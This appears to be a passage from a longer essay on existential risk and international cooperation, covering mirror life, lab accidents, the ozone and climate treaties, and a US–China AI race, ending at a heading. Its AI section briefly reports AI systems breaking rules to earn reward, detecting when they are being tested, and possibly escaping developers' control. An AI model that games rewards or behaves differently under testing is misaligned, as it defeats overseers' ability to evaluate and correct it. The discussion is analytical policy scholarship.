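In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread unchecked. They asked that nobody create such an organism without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Several laboratories had been pursuing mirror life as a long-term goal. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, their researchers had not seen the danger, and neither had most other scientists who had considered mirror life.

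Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. Some of the organisers wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. Some scientists also want to forbid an earlier step, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

No government ordered this halt, and no rival had to make a matching concession. But the researchers gave up only a distant goal in a small, poorly funded field. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reports that mirror life was probably at least a decade away when the warning appeared, and MIT Technology Review's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that some scientists doubt anyone can make it soon. The halt is therefore little evidence of what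 the researchers would do with a valuable discovery almost within reach. Soviet biologists in the 1970s, who had the same kind of training, lobbied for a weapons programme.

The halt will also be harder to maintain as the work gets easier. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisory board warned that further progress could increase "the range of actors who might attempt" it, according to BBC Science Focus. Even if nearly every biologist in the world supported a norm against mirror life, one who disagreed could then cause it to fail.

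### Dangers that no government chooses

Realists, liberals and constructivists mainly try to explain what governments decide. Liberals and constructivists also study private groups, scientists and campaigners, but largely because these people change what states want. This leaves out much of the danger from biology, because accidents, laboratories and individuals can cause a disaster that no government wanted.

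Nobody in the Kremlin decided to release anthrax over Sverdlovsk. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of a Soviet military institute, caught plague while working on a vaccine and travelled to Moscow before he had symptoms. He infected two other people and all three died, but the city's health officials stopped the disease from spreading further. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them, though he died before he could stand trial.

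Deterrence cannot prevent an accident, and a treaty between governments has only an indirect effect on a laboratory worker. The number of laboratories that could cause a catastrophe matters more. Suppose that each one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, through an accident or a single malicious employee. With ten laboratories the yearly risk is about 0.1%, but with a thousand it is about 9.5%, even if every government is honest and at peace.

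Governments license laboratories, pay for many of them and have selfish reasons to prevent leaks at home, as defenders of the three theories can point out. Rivalry between states can also make accidents worse. The Sverdlovsk plant existed because of the Cold War, and Soviet officials concealed the exact nature of the disease while people were dying of it. But the theories explain the rivalry and the secrecy much better than they explain the missing filter, and they give little help in judging how safe a laboratory is when no state intends any harm.

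## The ozone layer and the climate

Ordinary industry can also endanger everyone without any government intending harm. In the 1970s chemists discovered that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to limit these gases, and they have since phased out nearly all of them. Governments have negotiated over climate change for almost as long, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025. Liberals explain this difference better than realists or constructivists do, but mainly by pointing to advantages in the ozone case that few existential threats share.

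### Public goods and free riding

An intact ozone layer is a public good, because no one can stop a country from benefiting from it, and one country's benefit does not reduce the others'. Each country is therefore tempted to free-ride, or benefit while others pay to protect the layer.

Suppose each of a hundred identical countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 3 to every country, including the one that makes it. If they all cut, each pays 10 and gets 300. But a country's own cut brings it only 3, so it does better by not cutting, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a hundred players. Repeating the game helps less than it does between two states, since a country that goes back to polluting to punish one free rider also harms the other ninety-eight.

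Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) made an exception for groups in which one member gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone. Such a group will get at least some of the good.

The economist Scott Barrett asked in 1994 what sort of treaty could survive free riding with no authority to enforce it. Such a treaty has to enforce itself, which means that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the example, members who act together will cut only if there are at least four of them, since four cuts bring each member 12 for a cost of 10. If one of the four left, the other three would stop cutting, and the leaver would lose its gain of 2. With five members, each gains 5, but one that left would get 12 because the other four would keep cutting, so the treaty shrinks to four members. The world then gains 1,160, about 4% of the 29,000 it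 would gain if all hundred countries cut.

A penalty on outsiders can turn this prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that a country outside the treaty loses 0.1 in trade for every member. Joining costs a country 7 on balance (the 10 it pays less the 3 it gets back), so joining is better if more than 70 others have joined, and staying out is better if fewer than 70 have.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

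In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were drifting into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and free chlorine that destroys ozone. Many Americans stopped buying CFC spray cans, and the US government banned most of them in 1978. In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused this loss. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

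Roughly twenty companies made nearly all the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A ban would let DuPont sell expensive substitutes that few firms could make, instead of cheap CFCs that many could.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If only the United States cut its CFCs, its cost would be the same and its benefits would still be $1,373 billion, 65 times the cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) concludes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that acting alone was worthwhile for some countries, including the United States. In Olson's terms, the United States was the member willing to pay by itself. It also stood to gain another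 $2,200 billion if the rest of the world joined in, so it had good reason to recruit other countries.

Sunstein's lesson is that governments should rely on such calculations. Grundmann disputes the history behind this lesson in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), and Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein, doubts that cost–benefit analysis is reliable. The exact figures deserve little trust, since many of the deaths were expected several decades later. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 65 before the costs of acting alone exceeded the benefits.

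Other countries had less to gain. China and India expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerator, and CFCs were the cheapest way to cool one. The protocol therefore restricted members' trade with non-members in CFCs and, later, in products containing them. It also took effect only after eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no country had to act before the others. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, credit the trade restrictions with enforcing the treaty. If a country loses more from the restrictions than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as it is sure that others will. The threat was also credible, because the members' own chemical companies were happy to lose foreign competitors.

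In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and all 198 eligible parties now belong.

Governments report their own production, and scientists can check the reports against measurements of the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years, and in 2019 they traced roughly half the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

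### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The UN's Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

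The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

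Some of the delay now comes from an exemption in the treaty. Factories may still use ozone-depleting gases as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators expected only about 0.5% to leak and the practice to decline. But this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% leaks. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study's estimate that these leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by seven years.

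The members have also extended the protocol to cover a climate problem. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut HFCs too, and allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) puts the number of ratifications at 176. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) says that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

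Even this regime has trouble with funding and verification. In November 2026 its members agreed on a 2027–29 budget of $695 million for the fund, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. allAfrica reported that their own experts had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. Measurements of one gas, HFC-23, still do not match what countries report, and the members could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

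### Why the climate treaties are weaker

Nearly every country and industry emits carbon dioxide. In 2025 the world released about 38 billion tonnes from fossil fuels, of which China produced around a third and the United States about an eighth. No company had a substitute for coal, oil and gas as DuPont had for CFCs.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions limits for rich countries only. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that it would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. A government that counted only its own country's gains would support Montreal and reject Kyoto, as the United States did. It signed Kyoto but never ratified it. Solar panels and batteries have since become far cheaper and estimates of climate damage have risen, so climate action would probably look better in a new calculation. Each country would still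 be paying for cuts that mostly benefit others.

Kyoto's penalty was also easy to escape. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it negotiated its own target for that period and could leave the treaty. Canada was far above its limit when it announced in 2011 that it was leaving, and it faced no penalty.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish countries. These terms brought in nearly every government, as Barrett's model would predict for a treaty that requires little of its members. The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries kept their pledges, and by 2.8°C under the policies then in place. Both estimates exceed the agreement's goal of keeping warming "well below" 2°C, but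 they are lower than forecasts made before the agreement.

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. In the same month, President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the 1992 convention that is the basis for all the climate talks. Governments were still divided over fossil fuels and finance when ministers arrived in Turkey for the COP31 climate summit in November, according to Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* (2026).

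Trade penalties are harder to use against climate change than they were against CFCs, because making almost anything releases carbon. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods. But a tariff high enough to change a large country's energy policy would also hurt the countries imposing it, and might start a trade war.

### Games about a shared catastrophe

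Fear of disaster might make people cooperate where penalties cannot. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested this in the laboratory with groups of six students, giving each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they faced a 90%, 50% or 10% risk of losing it all, depending on the group. At 90%, five of ten groups reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. At 50%, one of ten succeeded, and at 10%, none did.

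Players facing a 10% risk had a financial reason not to contribute. Someone who gave nothing could expect to keep €36 on average, while giving a fair share of the target left only €20. With a 90% risk, giving nothing left an average of €4 if the group failed, yet half the groups still failed. In a later experiment reported in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which added unequal starting sums to the 90% game, poorer players contributed more than their fair share.

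Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether it matters that nobody knows where the danger begins. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten, and ten groups played each version of a game. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, everyone lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips.

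If each player buys 15 chips, the group just reaches this threshold. A player who then buys none saves €6 but triggers the €15 loss, so nobody has a reason to cheat. In another version, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, and this uncertainty turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Once the group has 100 chips, each further one lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. An expensive chip then costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to its buyer (€0.05 plus 1% of €15), although it is worth €2 to the group as a whole.

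The players behaved much as this reasoning suggests. Eight of ten groups avoided the loss when the threshold was known, but none did when it was uncertain. In the uncertain case, the average group bought only 77 chips, although its members had pledged about 158 in total. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which ranged from €10 to €20, did not make groups less likely to avoid it.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated the comparison with 240 people in Australia, in groups of six over ten rounds. Some groups knew they had to collect $120, while others knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, two further sets of groups received a warning that narrowed the range.

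| Experiment | Condition | Successful groups out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Milinski and colleagues** | 90% risk of loss | 5 |
| | 50% risk | 1 |
| | 10% risk | 0 |
| **Barrett and Dannenberg** | Known threshold and loss | 8 |
| | Known threshold, uncertain loss | 10 |
| | Uncertain threshold, known loss | 0 |
| | Both uncertain | 0 |
| **Hurlstone and colleagues** | Known threshold | 9 |
| | Uncertain threshold | 3 |
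| | Warning that narrowed it to within 30% | 4 |
| | Warning that narrowed it to within 10% | 7 |

In the last experiment, success means collecting at least $120, the average of the possible thresholds. The narrow warning seems to have helped, but with only ten groups the difference between seven and three could be due to chance. A second study by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, had a similar result. Four of ten groups succeeded when the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, and none when the range was 140 to 160 or wider. Climate scientists' estimates of when an ice sheet will collapse are far less precise than that.

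These are small games in which students risk a few euros and no player has voters, an oil industry or a rival to consider, so they cannot show how governments will behave. But they separate two causes that are always mixed together in real negotiations, and their results resemble what governments have done about the climate. Governments have agreed on a limit, pledged less than it requires and done less than they pledged. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages between players improved the results, but committed free riders ignored them.

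### Power and shared knowledge

Realists can point out that the United States, the strongest state, wanted the ozone treaty and did not want the climate one. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, recall that Britain took roughly the opposite positions, moving slowly on ozone and supporting limits on greenhouse gases. Neither government was consistently cooperative, so national interest explains their choices better than a general attitude to treaties does. However, liberals would also accept this explanation.

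Concern about relative gains is more distinctively realist. Some European officials in the 1980s suspected that American companies already had CFC substitutes and wanted to take their export markets, but they signed anyway. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries and none for developing ones such as China. The vote seems to fit Grieco's argument, though Kyoto's high cost would have worried senators even if China had not been a competitor. The Kigali Amendment gives China a later schedule than the United States, but American firms made many of the new coolants, and the Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

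Constructivists better explain how the ozone problem got onto the agenda. Consumers turned against spray cans years before any treaty, when the danger was still a theory. Peter Haas argued that an "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared beliefs about causes and remedies, persuaded governments to act. But climate scientists are at least as well organised, and campaigners who present warming as a threat to all humanity have not achieved comparable results.

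Governments also bargain over the science. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* argues that states use the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research for them, to negotiate a shared understanding of the problem, and try to shift it to their advantage in the talks. In October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on when the panel should publish its next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Shared knowledge seems to have helped most on ozone, where acting on it was cheap.

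### When the conditions are missing

Liberal institutionalism explains these two cases fairly well. It accounts for the success on ozone and the failure on climate with the same few factors, and Barrett's version shows how a treaty can create some of them. The Montreal Protocol did not need a known threshold, because its trade penalties had the same effect as a threshold in laboratory experiments. Either may be enough to turn a free-rider problem into a stag hunt, in which each state does best by cooperating if enough others do.

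Many existential threats have neither a known threshold nor a solution that trade penalties can enforce. Nobody knows how many burning cities would cause a nuclear winter, or how many laboratories could work on dangerous germs before one of them caused a catastrophe. Trade penalties work when a government values the trade more than the thing it has to give up. This was true of refrigerator coolants, for which companies such as DuPont could supply substitutes, but a state that thinks a weapon protects its existence will not accept a substitute. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons through two decades of UN sanctions.

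The ozone negotiators also had room for error. The cuts they agreed on in 1987 were too small to save the ozone layer, but they deepened the cuts repeatedly as the evidence improved. Illegal CFC-11 production went on for years and caused only limited damage. If a single failure could end civilisation, governments may have no chance to correct a weak first treaty.

Liberals can reply that governments can use liberal theory to decide what to work on, such as cheaper substitutes, better monitoring and penalties that members would be willing to impose. This is good advice for slow dangers. But even on ozone, with most conditions in their favour, governments took thirteen years to agree on a treaty after Molina and Rowland's warning, and three more to agree on a full phase-out of CFCs.

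## Advanced AI and US–Chinese rivalry

Governments had decades to strengthen the ozone treaty, but they may have much less time to correct a mistake with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all mental work. Nobody has built such a system, but American companies are trying to, and American leaders describe the work as a race against China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss the dangers and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, though neither has promised to slow down.

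### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

In 1945 the US government owned the atomic bomb and the factories that made it, but today private companies build the most capable AI systems and decide when to release them. A president who agreed to limit AI would need these companies to comply, and would depend on them for much of the information about what they had built. The companies also have their own views on policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

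AI is also harder to count than missiles. Tests of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about which is ahead. Computer chips are the closest equivalent to the uranium that Barnard and colleagues wanted to control in 1946, since training a leading system takes huge numbers of them. But programmers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years.

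Unlike a bomb, which does nothing until somebody sets it off, an AI system may act on goals its builders did not intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but a system may find another way to earn the reward. Many goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a developer may not know which one the system has learned. Rendall and colleagues say that current systems sometimes knowingly break rules to earn a reward, citing reports on a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The most advanced systems can also often detect when they are being tested.

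Experts disagree about how serious this danger is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can define something that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were dangerous even before modern medicine, when they were hard to conceive of. This is a good answer to Fearon, but a government can't use it to estimate whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

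### Losing the race, starting a war or losing control

The "triple risk" in the title of their article is that a country that races might lose, provoke a war or build something it cannot control. At most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. Some analysts also think that spies would steal the winner's methods too quickly for its lead to last.

An AI race could cause a war if leaders expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage and attacked before it did. AI might help one side find the other's submarines and mobile missiles, and so destroy the second-strike capability on which deterrence depends. Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat such attempts, but even a mistaken fear of losing that capability could make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis. Leaders might also let AI make more military decisions to save time. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system automated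 part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. An AI race would also make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

An AI race makes loss of control more likely because building AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. It leaves less time for safety research, draws money and people away from that research, and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety. The least careful developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

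Taking superintelligence seriously would reduce some of these dangers and increase others, because it would give leaders better reasons both to be careful with their own projects and to attack a rival's. A government that regards superintelligence as science fiction will be careless with its own project, but it is very unlikely to risk a nuclear war to stop a rival's.

### A race in numbers

Some invented figures show how the temptation to race works. Two states are developing superintelligence, and each can be careful or race. Winning is worth 100 to a state, a rival's win is worth 40 and a disaster is worth 0. If both behave alike, each has an even chance of winning, while a state that races alone is sure to win unless there is a disaster. The risk of disaster is 5% if both are careful, 20% if one races and 35% if both do. When both are careful, each can therefore expect

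0.95 × (100 + 40)/2 = 66.5

The table gives the results for state A, first with these values and then with a rival's win worth 90.

| | Rival's win worth 40 | Rival's win worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both careful** | 66.5 | 90.25 |
| **A races, B is careful** | 80 | 80 |
| **A is careful, B races** | 32 | 72 |
| **Both race** | 45.5 | 61.75 |

In the first column, A does better by racing, whatever B does (80 against 66.5 if B is careful, and 45.5 against 32 if B races). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 45.5, when they could have had 66.5 by both being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second column, A does better by being careful, whatever B does (90.25 against 80 if B is careful, and 72 against 61.75 if B races). The technology is equally dangerous in both columns, and only the states' fear of each other differs.

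Care becomes the better choice once a government values a rival's win at more than about 68. At that point, the gap between defeat and disaster is about 2.2 times the gap between victory and defeat. Most people would probably place extinction much further below defeat than that. A government that races must therefore either think a rival's victory is almost as bad as extinction or doubt that the risks are this high.

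Both attitudes are possible. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. Doubt about the risks also favors racing. If a leader thinks each of the three risks is only a tenth as large, racing is the better choice unless a rival's win is worth at least 97. As with atomic control in 1946, the choice depends on an estimate of the danger, which the theory of rivalry does not provide.

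The game also changes if one reckless project is as dangerous as two, which is plausible if the danger is a single system escaping control. If the risk is 35% whenever anyone races, and a rival's win is again worth 40, a state that races alone gets 65. That is slightly less than the 66.5 from joint care, so a state should be careful if its rival is. But if the rival races, being careful brings only 26, while racing brings 45.5. This is a stag hunt, and by the earlier formula a state should be careful only if it is about 93% sure that its rival will be. The result is encouraging only if governments can become that sure of each other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, similarly calls the contest for superintelligence a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

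### When is a race most dangerous?

In the best-known published model, *Racing to the precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. This level is the probability that the team's AI causes no disaster, but a higher level slows the team down. "Enmity", *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. If a team values its own safe win at 1, it values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*.

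When two teams know each other's abilities and one leads by an amount *d*, the leader's safety level is

*s* = *d*/*e*

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's AI has only a 30% chance of being safe. Halving the enmity raises this to 60%.

The model's most surprising result is that teams run greater risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. This seems to contradict Keohane, who expects information to help states cooperate. But teams in the model learn only who is ahead, whereas arms inspectors also learn whether a rival is keeping a promise. Sharing test results without agreeing on any limits could therefore increase the danger, because governments would learn who is ahead but have no promises to check.

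*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, suggests that the closest race is not always the most dangerous, because a state far behind a bitter enemy may gamble. Suppose, using the values from the worked race, that a state's own win is worth 100 to it and disaster is worth 0. It is certain to lose if it is careful, while racing would give it a one-in-four chance of winning if disaster is avoided but raise the risk of disaster from 5% to 20%. If its rival's win is worth 40 to it, racing has an expected value of 44 and being careful 38. If its rival's win is worth 90, racing has an expected value of 74 and being careful 85.5. American chip controls could therefore make American companies safer by lengthening their lead, but could also make Chinese companies more reckless, depending on how badly China's leaders think they would fare in a world dominated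 by the United States.

All these models treat a state as a single player and assume it knows the risks. Neither assumption is realistic, but the models help show where people disagree. Someone who wants to race and someone who wants to stop may agree about the structure of the game and differ only about *e* or the chance of disaster.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made their remark about the Cold War in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes a way for rivals to restrain each other without trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Under their plan, a state that tried to gain dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". Rivals could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training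 run, then attack power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but sabotage resembles preventive war because it would have to come before the rival had attacked anyone. It would also have to succeed, because a failed attack would leave the rival's AI intact and give the rival a grievance.

A government's willingness to carry out the threat depends on how much it fears losing. Suppose that a rival will win unless somebody stops it, and that stopping it would restore a balance worth 70 to the government. An attack has a 60% chance of success, a 30% chance of failing without further consequences, so that the rival still wins, and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, worth 0. If the rival's win is worth 40, attacking has an expected value of 54 and is the better choice. If the rival's win is worth more than 60, attacking is the worse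 choice. The threat is therefore most believable from a government that dreads its rival's victory, and such a government is also the most likely to race.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that a state would find it hard to tell when a rival had crossed the line, and could not be confident that an attack would stop it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, listed changes the plan would need before it could work as a deterrent. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they think a government that could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might risk war, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba.

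These criticisms are strong against the claim that the plan would create a stable system like nuclear deterrence, but weaker against the prediction that frightened governments will try sabotage anyway. Hidden cyberattacks take few resources to attempt, and Hendrycks and his colleagues could fairly argue that clear rules about them would be safer than none.

### The argument over racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in June 2024. He argued that the United States needed to stay ahead because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", including time to make superintelligence safe before anyone else built it. He thought Washington could then use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime.

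Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this, since the leader's safety level rises with its lead. But racing does not produce a lead if the rival speeds up equally. A government would also have to give up some of its lead at the critical moment, after years of telling its public that winning was what mattered. Rendall and colleagues add that China might attack before the United States finished building superintelligence, and that an American monopoly on it could help a dictator take power at home.

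They also doubt that China is racing. They see less secrecy and control of technology than in the nuclear arms race, and little public evidence that Chinese leaders are trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from government support and light regulation.

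China could be hiding its efforts, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that people there were starting to talk about superintelligence. Even if China is careful, the United States still has a reason to race, because the first column of the table shows that a state gains by racing when its rival is careful. But if China is not racing, American leaders cannot claim that China has forced them to race, and they risk provoking it to start.

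Rendall and colleagues recommend improving AI safety, both alone and with China, and sharing the results, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the worked example of a race, safety methods that cut every risk to a tenth would leave both states better off racing with them (67.55) than being careful without them (66.5). Safer technology also makes racing more tempting, so some of the benefit could disappear. Improving safety still seems the best available option, mainly because it does not depend on the other side's promises.

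### From Bletchley to Washington

In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union declared at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

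The same month, an official commission advised the US Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level AI. The Trump administration called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race* and promised to remove regulation that might slow American companies. In 2026 Trump announced, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

By September 2026 several leaders of those companies had publicly supported slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, claiming that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Trump played down the calls for a slowdown.

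Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill that month, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law, and it would bind only the United States. In the worked example of the race, such a ban would make sense even if China did not follow, provided that Americans valued a Chinese win at 90 rather than 40.

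Trump received Xi in Washington later in September. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI during trade talks, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. After the summit, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese one uses "AI". The next exchange is due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

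The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, but the two governments have not said what counts as an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A government that reported a serious incident would admit a weakness and perhaps reveal how advanced its companies were. It would also need those companies to tell it about the incident first. Even a prompt warning can fail to reach the right people, as Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch did.

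Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the United States and China need to make a habit of talking before an emergency. The summit made a modest start. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that it produced no major breakthroughs, though the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China's foreign ministry welcomed further talks with Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

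### What happened in November

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced systems. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

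Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that competition between the two countries would not affect this. The word "major" is open to interpretation, and a person who has thirty seconds to approve a computer's list of targets would still count as "involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

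The Chinese account of the meeting differs from Bessent's. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military use. Trump told the other Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, for the fourth time in 2026.

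### What each theory can explain so far

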